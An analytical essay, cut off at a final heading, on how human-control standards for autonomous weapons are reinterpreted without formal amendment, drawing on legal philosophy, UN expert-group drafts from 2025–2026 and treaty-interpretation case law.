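# How "meaningful human control" and similar standards are reinterpreted without formal amendment

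## What it means to change a human-control standard without amending it

Many laws, military directives and contracts use short phrases to reserve certain decisions for people. US weapons policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", the European Union's law on AI requires "human oversight", and campaigners brought "meaningful human control" over weapons into United Nations talks. A human-control standard is any such phrase that requires a human part in a decision, and its reserved decisions are the ones it requires a human to take. Few of these texts define their phrase. Courts, armed forces and regulators interpret it, and they can change their interpretation while the wording stays the same.

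Suppose an armed force has a rule that an officer must decide on every use of lethal force. When the force adopts the rule, an officer studies a target, weighs the danger to civilians and gives the order. Ten years later, a machine finds and attacks the targets while the officer watches a screen and can press a button to call off an attack. The force has not amended the rule, and its lawyers advise that the officer still "decides" because she switched the system on and could have stopped it. A benefits agency can reinterpret a rule in the same way. "An official must decide each claim" at first means that an official reads the file, and later that an official supervises the software that grants and refuses claims.

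Some writers now argue openly for a shift of this kind. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, Michael Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has made human approval of every engagement unworkable, because jamming cuts the operator's link to the drone and attacks come faster than anyone can review them. Carey would attach human responsibility to the earlier choices of which program a weapon runs (what it may attack, and how independently) and where and when it may run it. Commanders of warships with the Aegis air-defence system already choose among such programs and do not approve each intercept. The argument has force, since an officer may exercise more judgment when classifying a square of the map in advance than when approving machine-picked targets in seconds. But an armed force whose rule requires a human to "decide" could adopt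 Carey's scheme either by rewriting the rule or by announcing that drawing the map counts as deciding.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the officer's change of role in terms of "the loop", the cycle of steps by which a system reaches a decision and acts on it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) repeats the definitions for weapons that Human Rights Watch published in 2012. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human's command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and uses force by itself, while an operator supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does so without any human input. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" is closest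 to its operator-supervised category.

General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of North American air defence, told a Senate committee in February 2020 that the United States had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop for the sake of speed. By 2024, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

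DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the labels "in," "on" and "out of the loop" are a poor way to limit anything. DiNapoli's example is a driver who steers and sets the adaptive cruise control. That driver is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it if the loop is only managing speed and distance. Military cases raise the same problem. A pilot might "call plays" for a formation of drones that work out the details themselves. Some would put that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of it. The labels also set no minimum for the quality of the human's part, so a person who clicks "approve" without reading is in the loop.

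An institution can therefore keep the label and change the practice by redefining what the loop covers. Even current US policy is in dispute. According to a Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the department's weapons directive, but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats the belief that US policy requires a human in the loop as a myth.

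### Why the words leave room

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher of the Vienna Circle, named the underlying problem "open texture" in a 1945 paper, *Verifiability*, well before anyone built such weapons. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, gives the original German as "porosity of concepts". A word with open texture has clear cases but leaves others undecided, including cases nobody foresaw. Waismann's example was gold. Chemists can define it precisely, but if a substance passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation, past usage would not settle whether to call it gold. Unlike a vague word such as "heap", which is already unclear, a word with open texture may cause no trouble until an unforeseen case arises.

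The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). As Bix (1991) explains Hart's argument, a legal rule has a core of plain meaning, and applying it often depends on how far a general term reaches. The rule "No vehicles in the park" plainly bans a family car. Whether it bans a bicycle or a toy car is uncertain, so an official has to choose in light of the rule's purpose. Hart called this uncertain zone the penumbra. The word "decide" has a core and a penumbra too. An officer who studies a target and orders the strike plainly decides, but it is uncertain whether an officer who approves a class of targets and a square on the map does.

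Hart's critic Lon Fuller did not accept even the core. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts their 1958 exchange, in which Fuller imagined local patriots mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule forbids it. Fuller concluded that a rule's words never settle a case without reference to the rule's purpose. If Hart was right, the word "decide" in a human-control standard rules out some readings (a person who never hears of a strike has not decided on it), and careful drafting can rule out more. On Fuller's view, a clause protects human decisions only as long as its readers agree on what the protection is for.

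Every general word has open texture, but drafters can leave more or less to later readers. Lawyers call provisions that leave less "rules" and those that leave more "standards". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, usually from a judge. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule tends to be worthwhile where the same situation recurs often. "An officer must watch live video of the target for a full minute before authorising an attack" would be a rule, whereas "appropriate human judgment" is a standard.

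Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes when a rule is given its content from how precise that content is. A standard can acquire very detailed content over the years, until everyone in an organisation understands "appropriate judgment" to require two analysts and a lawyer. Because that detail is in manuals, rulings and habits rather than in the standard's text, the organisation can drop the lawyer without amending the standard.

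Filling in a standard is not an abuse, because the text leaves details for someone to settle. Ronald Dworkin's distinction between a concept and a conception helps show when filling in a standard becomes replacing it. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin imagines a father who tells his children to treat others fairly. He wants them to be fair (the concept), not merely to copy his own opinions about fairness (his conception). If they later conclude that something he used to do was unfair, and refuse to do it, they are still following his instruction. Dworkin read the US Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" the same way. He argued that judges must ask what is in fact cruel, and may reject punishments the drafters would have tolerated.

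Human control looks like one concept with several conceptions, or accounts of what it requires. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional study, sets the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" beside the British "appropriate human oversight". Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, found that most states agreed autonomous weapons need some level of human control, but found no agreement on what the various terms for it mean. If the drafters of a text adopted only the general concept, an interpreter who replaces an old conception with a better one is following the text. If they adopted a specific conception, such as a person approving each target, the same change discards what they agreed. Much of the argument over any reinterpretation is about which of these the drafters did, and this is rarely clear from a phrase of two or three words.

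### Why drafters choose vague words

Drafters know most of this and still write vaguely, often for good reasons. States that can't agree on a definition can still sign a text that leaves the phrase undefined. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, traces how "meaningful human control" grew from a niche idea among campaigners into a central norm, which many states and UN bodies adopted while other states sharply disagreed. A definition would probably have stopped that progress early.

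Technology is another reason for vague wording. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained, as Just Security reports, that "appropriate" was deliberately vague because the right level of human judgment depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. A missile defence system with seconds to react requires different judgment from its operators than a drone that circles for hours, and nobody can list in advance the systems that engineers will build.

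Vague wording also lets negotiators who have run out of time leave the hard question to whoever applies the text, and each side can expect to win the argument later. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, offers a less charitable explanation in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026): "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". That is true of some texts, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the vaguest phrase of all came from people who wanted to restrain the weapons.

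### Four ways the content can change

**Formal amendment** changes a standard's wording through the prescribed procedure. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a provision by Senator Mark Kelly that would require "ultimate human responsibility" in the use of force and write the Pentagon's existing weapons policy into law. Legislators could read the text, vote on it and be held accountable for their votes. If Congress enacted it, weakening the wording would take another act of Congress.

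**Reinterpretation** changes what people take a standard to require without changing its wording. Kgomosotho's examples come from the years after the attacks of September 2001, when states defended new uses of force with terms such as "pre-emptive self-defence" and "expanded imminence", while the wording of the United Nations Charter's article on self-defence stayed the same. Kgomosotho objects that new vocabulary doesn't change states' obligations, which change only through explicit agreement or through practice consistent and widespread enough to make customary law. More than twenty years later, states remain divided over whether those readings are legitimate.

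**Redefinition** occurs when a body with the authority to define a term changes its meaning. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, reported from documents seen by Bloomberg that the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, opening the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) mentions 50 revised definitions in the service's own targeting publication, which incorporates updates from the joint doctrine. If an order uses one of those terms, a revised definition can change what the order means without anyone amending it. Whether a change counts as redefinition therefore depends on the text being considered. On June 5, 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. New wording would amend the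 directive, but it would be a redefinition for a contract in which a supplier promises to follow "department policy", because the contract's own wording would stay the same.

**Practice drift** happens when the text and its official reading stay the same but people do less of the deciding. It can happen without anyone intending it or any document recording it. A separate article in Just Security cites reporting that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting targets, often treated its recommendations as though a human had already made the decision. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

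Political scientists have studied similar changes in welfare states and regulatory agencies under the names "conversion" and "drift", which Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, call "hidden faces of institutional change". Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change*, define conversion as putting existing rules to new use, and drift as a change in the effect of rules because their surroundings have changed. American courts converted the Sherman Act of 1890, a law against business monopolies, when they applied it to trade unions. The US minimum wage is an example of drift. It reached $7.25 an hour in 2009, and inflation reduces what it buys each year that Congress leaves it unchanged.

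Reinterpretation is a form of conversion that works by changing what a text is taken to mean. Practice drift fits the concept of drift less neatly. Sometimes only the surroundings change, as when machines produce targets faster and the time an officer has for each one shrinks from an hour to a minute. At other times the staff change their own habits, which is closer to conversion, and Galvin and Hacker concede that the two often overlap in practice. In a 2004 article on the American welfare state, Jacob Hacker predicted that conversion is likely where formal change is hard to get and the people who run a policy have wide discretion in applying it. A treaty centred on "meaningful human control" would meet both conditions if its parties could hardly ever agree to amend it and armed forces applied the standard to themselves.

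### The question

A new reading of a human-control standard changes the standard when it removes a step the standard reserved to humans. Many new readings leave those steps intact. If a court holds that an official may "decide" a claim on a tablet as well as on paper, the official still takes every step she took before. But an officer who used to choose targets and now watches a machine choose them has lost a step, whatever lawyers call his remaining role. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which steps the standard originally reserved to humans, and a vague phrase does not list them.

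Specific wording can rule out some readings of a clause. For example, "A person must approve each target" leaves little room to argue that drawing a map is enough. But such a clause may fit badly with systems its drafters never imagined, which increases the pressure to reinterpret it. Wording alone also cannot make the person who approves each target look at it first.

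## Establishing what a standard requires humans to decide

The baseline of a human-control standard is the best description of which decisions it reserved to humans when it was adopted. A critic who accuses an armed force or agency of changing the standard has to work out that baseline from the text and surrounding documents, and sometimes finds that nobody ever agreed on one.

### Collecting the evidence

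Establishing what a standard requires humans to decide starts with the full text, including the preamble, the annexes and the clauses around the phrase. A measure that states "should" take is weaker than one they "must" take, and a list that opens with "inter alia" (among other things) is deliberately incomplete. The definitions come next, and the useful one is often of a term other than the standard itself. For example, if a text defines an autonomous weapon as one that chooses its own targets and then permits such weapons, it lets the weapon make that choice instead of a human, whatever else it requires.

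Drafting history, which includes earlier drafts, rejected proposals and statements of how delegations understood the words, needs careful labelling. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, lists four dated drafts of a text on autonomous weapons between December 2025 and September 2026. The clause on human control was paragraph 6 of its section in December, paragraph 36 in July and paragraph 35 on 3 September, so a note that cites "paragraph 36" is of little use without the draft's date. The records also vary in quality. In the United Nations' transcripts of the talks, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), speech-recognition software changed "LAWS", the acronym for lethal autonomous weapons systems, to "laws". The UN warns that such transcripts are not official records.

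The remaining evidence is what officials said the standard meant around the time they adopted it, in a speech, a commentary or a statement for the record. An explanation from ten years later is good evidence of how officials read the standard by then, but including it in the baseline would hide the change the critic is looking for.

### The decision inventory

The next job is to turn this material into a decision inventory, a list of the steps in a decision that marks which ones the standard requires a human to take. "Deciding on a strike" covers at least seven steps:

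1. **Define the class of target.** Someone settles what kinds of object the weapon may attack, such as radar stations. A weapon that finds its own targets needs this in the form of a "target profile", which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. (Article 36 is a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law.)
2. **Nominate.** Someone or something picks out a particular object as a candidate.
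3. **Verify.** Someone checks that the object is what it appears to be, and still is.
4. **Weigh civilian harm.** Someone compares the harm expected to civilians with the military advantage.
5. **Authorise.** Someone gives the order.
6. **Set time and area.** Someone fixes where the weapon may operate and for how long.
7. **Abort.** Someone calls off the attack if the situation changes.

Each step gets one of three marks. A step is *required* if the wording, or an explanation the adopting body agreed on, assigns it to a person. It is *left open* if the wording addresses the step but careful readers could disagree on whether a person must take it. It is *not mentioned* if the text does not mention a person's role in it. Other law may still require a person to take a step marked *not mentioned*, so the mark does not mean a machine may take it.

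For example, the clause "An officer must approve each target" requires an officer to authorise each target, but "approve" may or may not include verifying it. The clause does not mention the other five steps, so an armed force could hand nomination to software without reinterpreting the clause.

It also helps to record how often a person must take each required step. An officer might weigh civilian harm for every strike, or only once before a weapon spends six hours over a district. Many of the disputes below are between people who agree on the steps but disagree about how often a person must take them.

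### What "meaningful human control" reserved

Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), traces the phrase to a paper on British policy that Article 36 published in 2013. The paper used the phrase to set a requirement for how soldiers conduct attacks, asking the government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks". It also used the phrase to limit which weapons may exist, asking for a stronger commitment not to develop systems that could attack without such control. A drone that can strike alone, but whose operator approves every strike, would meet the first requirement but might well fail the second.

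The 2013 phrase specifies very little about what humans must decide. "Over individual attacks" implies that a person has some part in each attack, so it arguably requires a person to authorise each one. The phrase leaves the other steps open or omits them. The word "elaborate" suggests that the campaigners knew this and wanted the government to specify what humans must decide.

Explanations of the phrase soon followed, but they differed. Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, told a UN meeting in May 2014 that it could be seen to require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". Under that reading, people would have to weigh civilian harm in each strike. But Zamani quotes an early contributor who later described the idea as "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems", a requirement that an armed force could meet from headquarters.

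The most useful evidence of what the phrase originally meant is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for UN delegates written in partnership with Article 36. It treats "meaningful" mainly as a signal that the concept still needs a collective definition. Moyes was Article 36's managing partner, so one of the phrase's sponsors was describing it in print as a placeholder. The paper starts from only two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not count as exercising control.

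Other groups had already begun to define what human control requires. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, collects their lists. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted a commander to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely accidental harm, and a way to stop the attack quickly. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing in 2015 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked for informed and conscious decisions about the use of weapons, enough information to ensure that the action was lawful, tested weapons, and trained operators. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for strict limits on the task, targets, place and time, as well as room for human oversight and the ability to switch the weapon off.

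| Step | Robot-arms committee (2014) | Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | Roff and Moyes (2016) | Red Cross (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the class of target | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |
| Nominate | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Verify | Required | Left open | Left open | Not mentioned |
| Weigh civilian harm | Required | Left open | Left open | Not mentioned |
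| Authorise | Required | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Set time and area | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left open | Required |
| Abort | Required | Not mentioned | Left open | Required |

Some of these marks are debatable, but the pattern is fairly clear. The robot-arms committee and the Red Cross were both explaining "meaningful human control", yet their lists overlap only on aborting an attack. The committee reserved for humans the decisions an officer makes while looking at a target, while the Red Cross reserved those a planner makes beforehand. An armed force that moved its officers from watching targets to planning would abandon the committee's standard and move towards the Red Cross's.

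None of the four lists requires a person to pick out the target in the first place. Roff and Moyes's paper calls for "timely" intervention to abort, but it allows another system or process to intervene, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days.

Crootof's own proposal accepts the vagueness, for much the same reasons as drafters do, but limits how the standard can be read. She imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. One takes it to mean that a human approves every action, another that a human can veto actions, and the third that programming the weapon is control enough. (A blogger at the 2014 talks reported that a US delegate had implied the third view.) Her "floor" is that no reading may conflict with the existing law of targeting or weaken the protection it gives civilians. This would exclude a reading under which an officer's approval excused a disproportionate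 strike. But the floor doesn't reserve any of the seven steps for humans, so all three states could satisfy it.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for it.

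These conditions can catch a failure that an inventory misses. An officer who approves forty targets an hour without understanding them takes the authorising step on paper, but the strikes do not follow her reasons, and she may not understand enough to meet the tracing condition. However, the conditions have a serious weakness as a baseline because they do not reserve any step for a person, so nobody can use them to show later that such a step has disappeared. If a commander understood a weapon well, and it reliably avoided hospitals because the commander wanted it to, it could meet both conditions without anyone approving a strike.

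In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini called meaningful human control "little more than an empty box" and proposed five levels of control to give it content. At the first and highest level, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, the program selects the target and a human must approve. At the fourth, the program selects and attacks unless a human vetoes it. At the fifth, the program acts alone once activated. The top two levels would be the default for every weapon, and states could use a lower one only under exceptions they had agreed on. A veto might be enough for Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets, because its task is purely defensive.

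This proposal reserves the choice of target for humans, which the four lists in the table leave out. Amoroso and Tamburrini also object to a Dutch suggestion that commanders exercise control at the planning stage. They argue that this works when the targets are known in advance, but a loitering weapon may search an area for hours, and the conditions that justified launching it can change in that time. Their approach implies that a standard may need more than one inventory. If a text permits a veto for missile defence and requires approval for strikes in a city, each of these uses needs a separate inventory.

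### The wording in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has done most of the work. Its early texts were about responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a 2018 principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force. The eleven guiding principles in the group's 2019 report kept that idea and added that humans and machines could interact in various ways at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles do not reserve any particular step for a human, and a person can be responsible without having decided anything, as when a minister resigns over a subordinate's mistake.

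States gave more detail in submissions for a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General. According to Zamani, their elements of control included enough information about the weapon and its setting, and the ability to limit targets, duration, area and scale, and to change or interrupt the mission. Most of these elements are abilities that a commander may have without using, since someone able to interrupt an attack may never look at the screen while it happens.

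From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. It used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the word "meaningful" does not appear in the December 2025 version. The scholarly lists above explain a different phrase, so they may not be a reliable baseline for the UN text. The meaning of the new phrase was hardly more settled. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) responded to a list of questions from the chair, the first of which was whether the phrase required direct control at all.

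The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is specific enough to fill in an inventory. It says that human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through a list of measures.

| Step | Mark | Words relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Define the class of target | Required | Those responsible limit "the types of targets" |
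| Nominate | Not mentioned | The system itself can "identify, select, and engage a target" |
| Verify | Left open | "assessment of legal obligations by a human", covering the effects of identification and selection |
| Weigh civilian harm | Required, but perhaps only once | Human judgement is needed for compliance with the rule of proportionality |
| Authorise | Left open | "a responsible chain of command and control" |
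| Set time and area | Required | Limits on "duration, geographical scope" and a "defined perimeter" |
| Abort | Left open | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism |

"Required" overstates the force of these measures, since the text uses "should". The human legal assessment could be a check on each target or a single memo before launch. Because the clause on deactivation uses "and/or", a missile that destroys itself after ten minutes satisfies it even if nobody can recall the missile. Overall, the December text reserved the planner's decisions for humans but left most of the officer's open, much as the Red Cross's list had in 2016.

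Even this was provisional, since the text opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil society bulletin on the talks, also records participants complaining that language on predictability, traceability and reliability had been dropped between drafts. It had been restored by July 2026, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which the ICRC urged states to preserve the draft and the detail of its measures.

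The same paper shows why it is safer to quote a draft than to rely on a description of it. The ICRC regretted the loss of a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, and cited the December draft as having included it. The December clause reads "military objects". That may be loose drafting, but the difference matters because a bus that is a lawful target while carrying soldiers is still not a military objective by nature.

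### September 2026

The group spent much of its last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, discussing word order. The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate welcomed the change, explaining that the old phrase encouraged people to infer "a form of ongoing human control over the operation of the system", whereas humans might exercise judgment through system design, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom also approved, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new.

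The dispute over word order reflected a disagreement about how often humans must exercise judgment. Ireland had suggested that humans should remain able to give effect to their judgment throughout a system's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, because threats arrive within seconds, and that it contradicted the idea of autonomy. The ICRC, often the strictest participant, agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. It held that the law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Bangladesh worried that a reference to "indirect" control would let the human role become remote or merely procedural.

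Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were obligatory. The ICRC considered all of them required for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Two delegations could therefore accept the same list without agreeing that states had to apply everything on it.

On the final day, before the group finished the text, the chair read some understandings into the record. They include the clearest distinction anyone drew between two steps of the inventory, nominating targets and defining a class of them. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they describe only a class, and the system works out which objects belong to it,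 the system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The distinction between the two steps therefore sets the boundary of the whole category. Earlier that week, according to another United Nations transcript, a delegate argued that once people have determined the specific target, they have already made the critical judgment.

The meeting then moved behind closed doors. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the report. They removed the requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch listed other losses, including the references to design and development, explainability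 and traceability.

The December draft has no clause that refers to human review in those terms, so either a later draft added the clause that was reportedly deleted, or the newspaper was describing the human legal assessment in plainer words. If the account is right, anyone who later argues that the text requires a person to review each target will have to explain why negotiators took that out. The deletion would not show that states agreed review was unnecessary, because negotiators also delete things they consider obvious or cannot phrase. The day before, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair dropped a paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because of its wording. Some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. The paragraph could be dropped without anyone disagreeing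 with its substance. There is no similar public explanation for the human-review clause, because that discussion was not filmed.

The group adopted the report by consensus. As the chair presented it the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report still requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), thought that the report failed to reflect the group's full progress but gave enough foundation for treaty negotiations.

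Some governments had acted to limit what the text would require of them. Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase. Russia told the review conference's preparatory meeting that human control was important but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. At the same meeting, Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which Russia's position would allow.

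### The mandate to "elaborate"

The November 2026 review conference had to decide what the group would do next. The group's previous mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Most governments wanted to move on to negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate changed during the last night. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the group's new mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

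The group will work on this in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until after the drafting. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Article 36 had asked a government to elaborate that phrase thirteen years earlier. The instrument that the UN's experts have been instructed to develop may or may not contain something like it.

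### When there is no agreed baseline

Suppose the 2028 instrument requires "control and human judgment", and a state then fields drones whose commanders set the class of target, the area and the hours, and take no further part. On the evidence so far, the state would be choosing among readings that were available from the start, although critics will probably say that it has reinterpreted the standard. Israel described almost exactly this reading in 2026, Türkiye recorded a similar one, and Canada accepted that control could be indirect and could come before an attack. Where the parties never agreed on a baseline, a later reading specifies the standard for the first time rather than revising it.

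Critics of a first specification can still argue that it defeats the purpose of the rule, that it breaks the existing law of targeting, or that the state should have announced it openly. But they can't say that the state took away something the parties had agreed on.

An institution that wants to escape a standard can abuse this lesson by claiming that nobody knew what the standard meant. Arguing about one step at a time prevents this, because the parties may have firmly agreed on one step even if they left the next undefined. If the final instrument kept the limits on area and duration, a state that let its drones operate without them could not excuse itself by saying that "control" was vague. A government's own statements can also set a baseline for that government. If it assured its parliament when it signed that an officer would verify every target, dropping verification later would be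 a change for that government, even if its allies had never made a similar promise.

Recording the uncertainty mostly means leaving it unresolved. Each step in the inventory needs its mark, the exact words behind it, and the date and status of the document, since an adopted text, a draft, a machine transcript and a newspaper report differ greatly in their value as evidence. Where readings compete, the record should include who held each one and whether anyone objected at the time, though a delegation's silence does not prove that it agreed. A compromise between rival readings would be a standard that nobody proposed. Evidence from after adoption belongs in a separate column to keep it out of the baseline.

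For the UN text, an honest entry for "verify" might read as follows:

The draft of 18 December 2025 leaves open what verification a human must do. It has a human assess legal obligations, including the effects of target identification and selection, which could mean one assessment before launch or a check on each target. I found no agreed explanation of the wording. According to a second-hand press report from September 2026, negotiators removed a clause on human review of AI-identified targets, for unknown reasons. I therefore have low confidence that the parties agreed to reserve verification for humans. A side-by-side comparison of the July and September drafts, or a delegation's published notes, could change that assessment.

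## Telling interpretation from unacknowledged amendment

A decision inventory can show that a step has moved from a person to a machine, but not whether anyone was entitled to move it without changing the text. Lawyers have long argued over where interpretation ends and amendment begins, most precisely in the law of treaties, where an amendment can take decades and a new interpretation can be adopted much faster.

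### What treaty law allows

Under Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that governs other treaties, a reader starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3) adds any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means. It also adds their later practice in applying the treaty, but only if that practice "establishes the agreement of the parties" about the meaning. A practice that most governments follow but the rest reject does not meet this test.

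Amending a treaty is deliberately harder than interpreting it. Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties let the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Unless the treaty sets its own procedure, every party must be notified of the proposal and may take part in the negotiation, and a party that refuses the amendment keeps its old obligations. A few parties may also change the treaty among themselves if the treaty does not forbid it and the change leaves the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose intact.

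An agreed interpretation needs none of the formalities of an amendment. In many countries a government can agree to one without going back to the parliament that approved the treaty. A government that wants a lighter obligation therefore has good reason to call the change an interpretation, and may believe it is one.

The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the 1969 convention, once proposed an article that would have let parties modify a treaty through practice alone, but governments deleted it at the Vienna conference. The Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) state in Conclusion 7 that later agreements and practice can narrow or widen the range of possible readings. They presume that parties who adopt a reading intend to interpret the treaty, not amend it, and add that amendment by practice "has not been generally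 recognized". The UN General Assembly welcomed the conclusions, which are non-binding guidance.

The presumption protects the formal amendment procedure less than it seems to. Practice cannot openly amend a treaty, but because whatever the parties do is at first presumed to be interpretation, quite a large change can pass as interpretation. In an International Law Commission debate on the commentary, the special rapporteur, Georg Nolte, acknowledged that the scope for interpretation and the scope for modification are linked. Members had pointed out that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has sometimes stretched the ordinary meaning of words while staying within the bounds of interpretation.

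In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009), the ICJ stretched a treaty term to cover tourism. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate the San Juan river for purposes of "comercio", which Nicaragua argued had meant only trade in goods at the time. The Court held that when parties use a generic term in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration, a court should presume they intended its meaning to evolve. Judge Skotnikov reached the same result on narrower grounds. Costa Rican operators had carried tourists for at least a decade without protest from Nicaragua, so he thought practice had settled the point and the Court did not need to presume anything about what the parties intended in 1858.

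The 1946 whaling convention lets a state license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Australia argued that Japan's programme fell outside this exception, relying partly on International Whaling Commission resolutions that discouraged lethal methods. The ICJ refused to treat those resolutions as an agreed interpretation of the convention because many had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's. Australia still won, because the court found that the design of Japan's programme was not reasonable for its stated scientific aims.

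Both cases would matter for the instrument on autonomous weapons that UN experts are now to develop. "Human judgment" is at least as generic as "commerce", and a weapons treaty would probably have no end date, so a state could argue that the term's meaning should evolve with the technology. But if a dozen military powers shared a loose reading and Austria rejected it, the reading would have no better standing than the whaling resolutions.

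### Whether texts should grow

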